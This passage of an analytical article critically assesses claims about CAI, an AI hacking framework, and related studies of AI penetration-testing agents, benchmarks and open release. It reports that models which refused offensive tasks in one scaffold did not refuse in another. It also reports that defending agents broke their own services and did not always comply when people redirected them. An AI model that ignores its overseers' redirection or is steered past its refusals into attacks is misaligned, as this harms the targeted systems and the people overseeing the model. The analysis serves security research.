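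People also contributed to the result. One researcher monitored several copies of CAI at once, and some challenges needed human feedback. Its makers say CAI consistently solved medium targets alone, got 80–90% of the way through hard ones on a first run, and managed insane-level targets with human help.

### Is it 156 times cheaper?

The makers calculated the human cost by multiplying the human time by a wage of €45 ($48.54) an hour, for a total of $17,218. CAI cost $109 in model fees. The human total therefore includes the same idle hours as the speed comparison. About $5,600 of it is wages for the 116 hours that a single puzzle, SpookyPass, sat unsolved on a website.

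Without robotics and the three very easy challenges, the human cost falls to about $2,150 and CAI's to about $102, a ratio of 21. But CAI's figure leaves out the wages of the person supervising it. If one person on the same wage had watched every run in full, CAI's total would be about $1,610 and the ratio 1.3. One researcher can watch several runs at once, so the true ratio is probably between 1.3 and 21. It depends mostly on how much attention CAI needs, which nobody measured.

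The 98% saving in the December 2025 paper is relative to Claude Opus 4.5, not to human hackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put the cost of a billion tokens, roughly a month of continuous use, at $119 for a mix of alias1 and Opus, and $5,940 for Opus alone.

They did not measure this saving. Every cost in their table is k% of the full Opus price, so k = 20 saves 80%, k = 5 saves 95% and k = 2 saves 98%. This formula is correct only if Opus handles k of every 100 calls. But k is the length of each takeover, and the table does not account for how often Opus takes over. They also count alias1 as free because subscribers get unlimited tokens.

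Alias Robotics charges €350 a month for the subscription and makes the "unlimited" tokens conditional on "good usage". The full Opus price is slightly too high, because a billion tokens would cost about $5,180 at the stated prices and the average mix of input and output tokens. If Opus did handle 2% of the calls, it would cost $104, and a month's subscription would add about $378 at the exchange rate in the April paper, making the saving about 91%.

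That is still substantial for someone who runs agents all month. With lighter use, the subscription makes up more of the cost, and below about 75 million tokens a month, Opus alone would be cheaper. At 10 million tokens, Opus alone would cost $52, compared with $379 for the mixed setup.

### The bug bounty trial

CTF challenges are built to be solved, so real systems are a better test of whether CAI finds anything useful. For the April paper, Alias Robotics gave two groups one week each to use CAI to look for flaws through public bug bounty programmes. One group was non-professionals, and the other was three leading Spanish bug bounty hunters, whom the company paid. They sent reports to HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run such programmes, and to others. The severity scores below use CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10.

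| Group | Reported flaw | CVSS | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | Access key for a map service exposed in a web page's code | 6.5 | Duplicate |
| Non-professionals | User accounts that outsiders can list by guessing ID numbers | 5.3 | Duplicate |
| Non-professionals | No limit on the number of requests to a service | 6.5 | Informative |
| Non-professionals | Details of request limits visible to attackers | 6.1 | Rejected |
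| Non-professionals | Mismatched security certificate | 5.4 | Acknowledged |
| Non-professionals | CVE-2021-3618, a publicly catalogued flaw | 7.4 | None listed |
| Professionals | Way around a protection against misleading links | 4.3 | Awaiting triage |
| Professionals | Misleading links through a social media field | 4.3 | Awaiting triage |
| Professionals | Interception of a mobile app's traffic | 7.4 | Out of scope |
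| Professionals | Injection of commands into a database query | 7.5 | Awaiting triage |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' own table doesn't support their claim that the platforms' responses "confirmed that the bugs identified were valid" and, in most cases, relevant to security. One of the ten reports received an acknowledgement. Three were still awaiting triage, in which a programme decides whether to accept a report, and one had no reply listed. None of the three high-severity reports had been accepted. The makers did not disclose the targets, so outsiders cannot follow what happened to the reports later.

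The two duplicates are better evidence than they may seem, because a duplicate means that someone had already reported the same problem. CAI had therefore probably led an inexperienced user to something a human hunter also considered worth reporting. However, a duplicate does not give the company a new flaw to fix and usually earns no money. An "informative" label is weaker evidence, because programmes use it for accurate observations that need no action.

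The makers also conclude that non-professionals found significant flaws "at rates comparable to experts". Six reports against four are too few to compare rates, and the makers don't give the number of non-professionals or the hours either group worked. The non-professional group also included "researchers with varying levels of experience", so not all its members were beginners.

The trial didn't compare either group with people working without CAI, so it didn't test the makers' claim that professionals using CAI can be faster than human-only teams. A beginner with an ordinary scanner might have found the same exposed key or mismatched certificate. The professionals praised CAI's speed but complained that it examined only some of the web addresses it was given before moving on to exploitation.

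### Robots and heat pumps

The evidence that CAI helps find real flaws is stronger in robotics, the company's own field. Alias Robotics has published a series of case studies, though some involve known flaws. In one, the company used CAI to automate attacks on an industrial robot arm through flaws catalogued in 2020. In another, according to the company, CAI took control of a warehouse robot in 21 minutes at a cost of €3.56 by exploiting the lack of any login in ROS 1, a widely used robot software system.

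The heat pump case is more serious. Alias Robotics reports that Ecoforest heat pumps were reachable over the internet, had poorly protected password files, and all used the same installer password. The company used CAI to show that an attacker could take control within minutes. Alias Robotics is the only source for this account, which is clearer about CAI's part in the demonstration than about who first noticed the exposed pumps.

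CAI's role was smaller in the study of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In its list of case studies, Alias Robotics credits CAI with uncovering the robot's vulnerabilities and privacy violations. But in the technical paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attack on its Bluetooth connection to two human researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre. CAI ran on the robot, where it mapped network connections, drew up possible attacks and tried to log in anonymously to the manufacturer's servers. The servers rejected the logins, and for ethical reasons the team chose not to use the robot's own credentials.

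The best evidence that CAI finds real bugs is a March 2026 study of three consumer robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit CAI with finding 38 flaws: 9 in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner. CAI started with only each robot's product name. On the lawnmower, it found login details shared by the whole fleet, which gave access to 267 connected machines. On the window cleaner, the team confirmed 16 commands that anyone within Bluetooth range could send without logging in. These demonstrations make the study much more convincing than the bug bounty trial, although the researchers scored the severity themselves and did not confirm two of the exoskeleton flaws with working attacks.

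The speed claims are weaker. The authors estimate that CAI was 3 to 5 times as fast as experts, but acknowledge that their times "do not represent controlled measurements". They also write that finding the 38 flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, but an independent human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours.

The authors conclude that "anyone" with modern AI tools can now do this work, but their study did not test this claim. Human operators guided CAI throughout, and the authors work for or with a company that specialises in robot security. One of them, writing for the security firm IOActive (2026), argues that AI "compresses the expertise requirement". That is plausible, since all three robots lacked even basic login checks. Testing the claim would require giving the same robots to people without a background in robot security.

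## What do CAI's results say about automated hacking?

### How autonomous is CAI?

People guided CAI in the robot study, supervised it on Hack The Box and submitted its flags in the Dragos contest. Its makers nevertheless put it at the top of their four-level scale of autonomy. In the April 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues define the levels by which stages of a security test a tool can carry out itself.

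| Level | Plans | Scans for flaws | Exploits them | Fixes them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | No | No | No | No | Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks |
| 2. LLM-assisted | Yes | No | No | No | PentestGPT |
| 3. Semi-automated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4. Cybersecurity AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | CAI |

The scale counts stages but doesn't measure how often a tool succeeds or how long it can work without help. That may be why CAI's makers can credit it with "full automation across all capabilities" and, in the same paper, call fully autonomous systems premature and write that security work still requires human "teleoperation". They also write that human help significantly raises CAI's success rate, but the charts they cite compare CAI with people and models with one another. None compares runs with and without help, so the size of the human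 contribution is unknown.

In June 2025, Mayoral-Vilches extended the scale to six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. They run from level 0, working without any tools, to level 5, handling every security task in all conditions without a person, which no system can do. On this scale, CAI only "aims for" level 4, and its makers describe it as semi-autonomous in practice.

The June paper mainly criticizes XBOW, a company whose AI had topped a leaderboard on HackerOne. XBOW advertised a tester that needed no human input, yet its staff reviewed the reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that a system that cannot proceed without human clicks is at level 3 at most. By that rule, CAI did not reach level 4 at Dragos. The label matters because a buyer who believes a tool is autonomous may stop supervising it.

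Outside researchers also classed CAI as semi-autonomous. In the Stanford-led study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues left CAI out of their trial for that reason. It is therefore unclear how CAI would have compared with the professionals they tested on a live network.

### How much comes from the model?

CAI's makers have published one test that isolates the model's contribution, and the best model solved more than twice as many challenges as the weakest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave seven models the same 23 CTF challenges in CAI's simplest setup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, OpenAI's o3-mini 14, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 13 each, and GPT-4o 11. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, tested in two sizes, solved 10 and 8.

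CAI's makers conclude that closed models are much better at hacking than open-weight ones, which anyone can download. But they count DeepSeek-V3 as closed, although its developer had published its weights. DeepSeek-V3 solved 13 challenges, as many as Gemini and more than GPT-4o, while the best of the models they counted as open-weight solved 10. DeepSeek-V3 needed human help with one of the 13, and its model fees came to nine cents.

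The Stanford-led trial shows how much a scaffold can add to a model's performance. Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to several existing agents and to ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings. The researchers scored each flaw on its severity and technical difficulty, and counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours to match the professionals' time.

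| Entrant | Findings | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. With GPT-5 alone, it still scored 2.7 times as high as CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold, using the same model. Yet on Cybench's CTF challenges, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a gap of one challenge in 37, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They explain that ARTEMIS helps a model with long jobs rather than giving it new knowledge of hacking. It keeps notes, summarises progress and resumes where it stopped,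 whereas Codex gave up on the university network in under 20 minutes.

ARTEMIS came second in a single run, under easier conditions than a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues highlight the low cost of ARTEMIS with GPT-5, $18 an hour, but that version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 they give for a professional.

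ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals, in one case mistaking a return to the login page for a successful login. It had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a web page. But working from the command line helped it break into an old server that none of the professionals broke into, because their browsers refused to load the server's page.

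On shorter tasks, better models are reducing the difference in scores between scaffolds. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, tested five specialised scaffolds, not including CAI, on 104 web challenges published by XBOW. The scaffolds scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5.

A general coding agent did better than all five. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5, without any security additions, solved 67.3% of the same set. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different settings and Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the challenges. Codex's score fell when they added security instructions to its prompt.

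The best specialised scaffolds still scored higher than plain Codex. Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with the published scores of two of them, using the closest matching models. MAPTA was 9.6 percentage points ahead with GPT-5, and PentestGPT v2, a new design by Deng and colleagues, was 5.2 points ahead with GPT-5.2. But a newer model made more difference than either scaffold, with plain Codex reaching 92.3% on GPT-5.5.

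Scaffolds seem to matter more in long attacks that pass through several machines. Deng and colleagues studied 200 failed runs and traced 58% of the failures to poor planning, which better tools did not fix. Agents forgot passwords they had already found, or kept trying one unpromising route. PentestGPT v2 estimates how hard each route is and drops the bad ones. It took over four of the five machines in a practice Windows network, while earlier systems took over two at most.

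CAI's contest results come almost entirely from shorter tasks, so they are probably due more to the models than to the framework. Claude Code nearly tied with CAI at the AI vs Humans contest, which also suggests this.

### Is AI better at attack or defence?

In October 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used CAI to test whether AI is better at attacking or defending. They staged 23 matches on Hack The Box between two teams, both running CAI with Claude Sonnet 4. On each team, one agent attacked the opponent's machine while another defended the team's own, identical machine. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their own services went down.

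| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Rate | p-value, compared with break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Did both and had no intruders | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

Defence does better than attack only if fixing one flaw counts as success, even when the fix breaks something else. Under the stricter definitions of success, the difference is not statistically significant. Alias Robotics presents the result as the first controlled evidence against the view that AI favours attackers.

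The evidence is weak because a non-significant difference in a small sample does not show that two rates are equal. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point advantage for defence to a 29.7-point advantage for attack. The two jobs also differed in difficulty, since defenders started with the administrator password to their machine and attackers had only a network address.

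The matches are better evidence of how limited the agents were. Twelve of the 23 ended in a draw, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. Defending agents often damaged their own services by changing settings unrelated to any flaw. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, which did not always comply.

### What do the benchmarks leave out?

Later that month the company published CAIBench, a collection of security tests for AI. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) concludes that models do much better on tests of security knowledge than on practical tests. The paper reports scores of 70–89% on knowledge tests, although its table includes scores as low as 61%. On practical tests, the best model solved 46% of the Cybench challenges, and alias1 solved 6 of 27 challenges involving robots.

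The gap is plausible, but these scores are hard to compare. Most of the knowledge questions are multiple choice, so a model can gain points by guessing. The 20–40% "success" that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report for attack/defence is the share of machines on which one model beat another. That share depends on the opponent, and two excellent models that drew on every machine would both score zero.

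They also claim that CAI with alias1 scored 2.6 times as high as the next best agent in attack/defence. That figure compares CAI's best scores from four matches with each rival's score from one. Claude Code and Codex each took 42.6% of the points in its match against CAI, so CAI scored about 1.35 times as high as each of them.

Those matches also used only two machines, both from the easiest level. In a separate test, alias1 played GPT-5 on all ten of the benchmark's machines, with both models running in CAI. It won on the same two machines, drew on four and lost on four.

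Another weakness of flag counts is that they record only whether an agent captured the flag, not how many flaws it found. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, instead scored three agents on the flaws each one reported in three applications with 108 known flaws. CAI was not among the agents. One of the applications was an ordinary CTF challenge that contained 20 flaws. No agent found all 108 flaws in one run, whichever model it used.

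Repeating the test helped some agents more than others. With Claude Sonnet, an agent called Strix found nearly twice the share of flaws over three runs combined that it found in an average run. Another agent, PentAGI, accumulated false alarms with the same model. CAI's contest scores don't measure how many flaws it misses or how many false alarms it raises, and a company would need to know both before relying on it.

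### Did AI labs understate their models' abilities?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accuse the major AI labs of playing down their models' hacking ability for commercial reasons. They argue that the labs test models without proper tools, which keeps the scores low. Their main example is o3-mini, which OpenAI's safety report concluded did not advance real-world exploitation enough to indicate "medium risk". They report that o3-mini solved 14 of their 23 challenges, which they believe directly contradicts OpenAI.

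OpenAI's threshold was about attacks on real systems, so there is no contradiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to solve a hard challenge, so all 14 challenges that o3-mini solved were easier. In CAIBench's later grading, "very easy" challenges suit beginners and high school students, and "medium" ones suit university students. A model could solve many of these and still be little use for attacking a well-maintained company network.

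The makers' argument about testing methods is better supported. In the Stanford-led trial, GPT-5's score ranged from 19.4 to 53.2 depending on the scaffold. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and found nothing, although the same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS. A lab that tested a model only in a poor scaffold could seriously underestimate what an attacker might do with it. OpenAI had warned that better scaffolding could substantially raise its results. This is a normal thing to disclose, though the makers treat it as a hint that OpenAI under-reports on purpose.

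They offer no direct evidence that the labs meant to hide what their models can do. Anthropic published Claude's failures in elite hacking contests along with its successes. Lin and colleagues also cite 2025 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of attackers using the labs' models, including what Anthropic called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Such reports are hard to reconcile with a policy of hiding the models' abilities, though they don't prove that the labs' earlier tests were good enough.

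### Who gains from open release?

CAI's makers argue that only large companies can run successful bug bounty programmes, and that a free tool lets smaller companies test their own systems. They also want the public to see what AI can do. Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS for similar reasons, and they argue that the extra risk is minimal because comparable tools already exist and others are easy to build.

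Attackers can also use CAI, however, and if it helps an untrained employee find flaws in a company's systems, it can help an untrained criminal do the same. The bug bounty trial gave only weak evidence that CAI helps beginners, which weakens the arguments both for and against releasing it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticise Meta for releasing open models with guidelines that shift responsibility onto users, but their own two ethical principles for releasing CAI, wider access and transparency, do not address misuse either.

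A model's refusals offer limited protection, as ARTEMIS showed. An attacker can also run an open-weight model privately, so no AI company can see the activity or cut off access.

Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders, because they need only one exploitable flaw and can fail many times, while defenders must make repairs without disrupting the service. Some organisations, such as hospitals, take a long time to install fixes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge these delays, but defenders in their matches could change their machines at once.

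Attackers have begun to use AI, and Lin and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they ranged from states to groups seeking money. They also wrote that most real break-ins rely on familiar methods, such as reusing stolen passwords, tricking users and exploiting unpatched flaws. This doesn't show that attackers have used CAI itself.

Organisations with poor basic security are probably most at risk, because CAI and similar tools mostly apply known techniques quickly. These organisations could also gain the most from a free testing tool, but only if they have someone to run it and fix the flaws it finds.

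### Will most security work be autonomous by 2028?

The April paper begins by forecasting that "most cybersecurity actions will be autonomous, with humans teleoperating" by 2028. The two halves of this forecast conflict, because a teleoperated machine is normally one that a person controls from a distance. The makers don't define an "action" or explain how they chose the date. They also predict that AI testing tools will outnumber human testers by 2028, citing unspecified "current trends and adoption rates". That would be easy to achieve, because one person can run many copies of a program.

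The main forecast is modest if an action means a single command, because ordinary scanners already send huge numbers of requests without human approval, and agents such as CAI already run most of their own commands.

The forecast is much bolder if it refers to whole security tests, from choosing a target to confirming the repair. Deng and colleagues judged in February 2026 that fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant", citing attacks that need new ideas, defences designed to deceive, and campaigns lasting several weeks. Plain Codex improved so much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 that this judgement could soon be out of date.

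Even if models improve, there will still be reasons to keep people involved. Mayoral-Vilches notes that someone may have to decide how to disclose a serious flaw responsibly, and suggests that level 5 may remain theoretical for ethical, legal and strategic reasons. By 2028, AI could plausibly do most of the steps in a security test while people still choose the targets and decide what to do about the findings.
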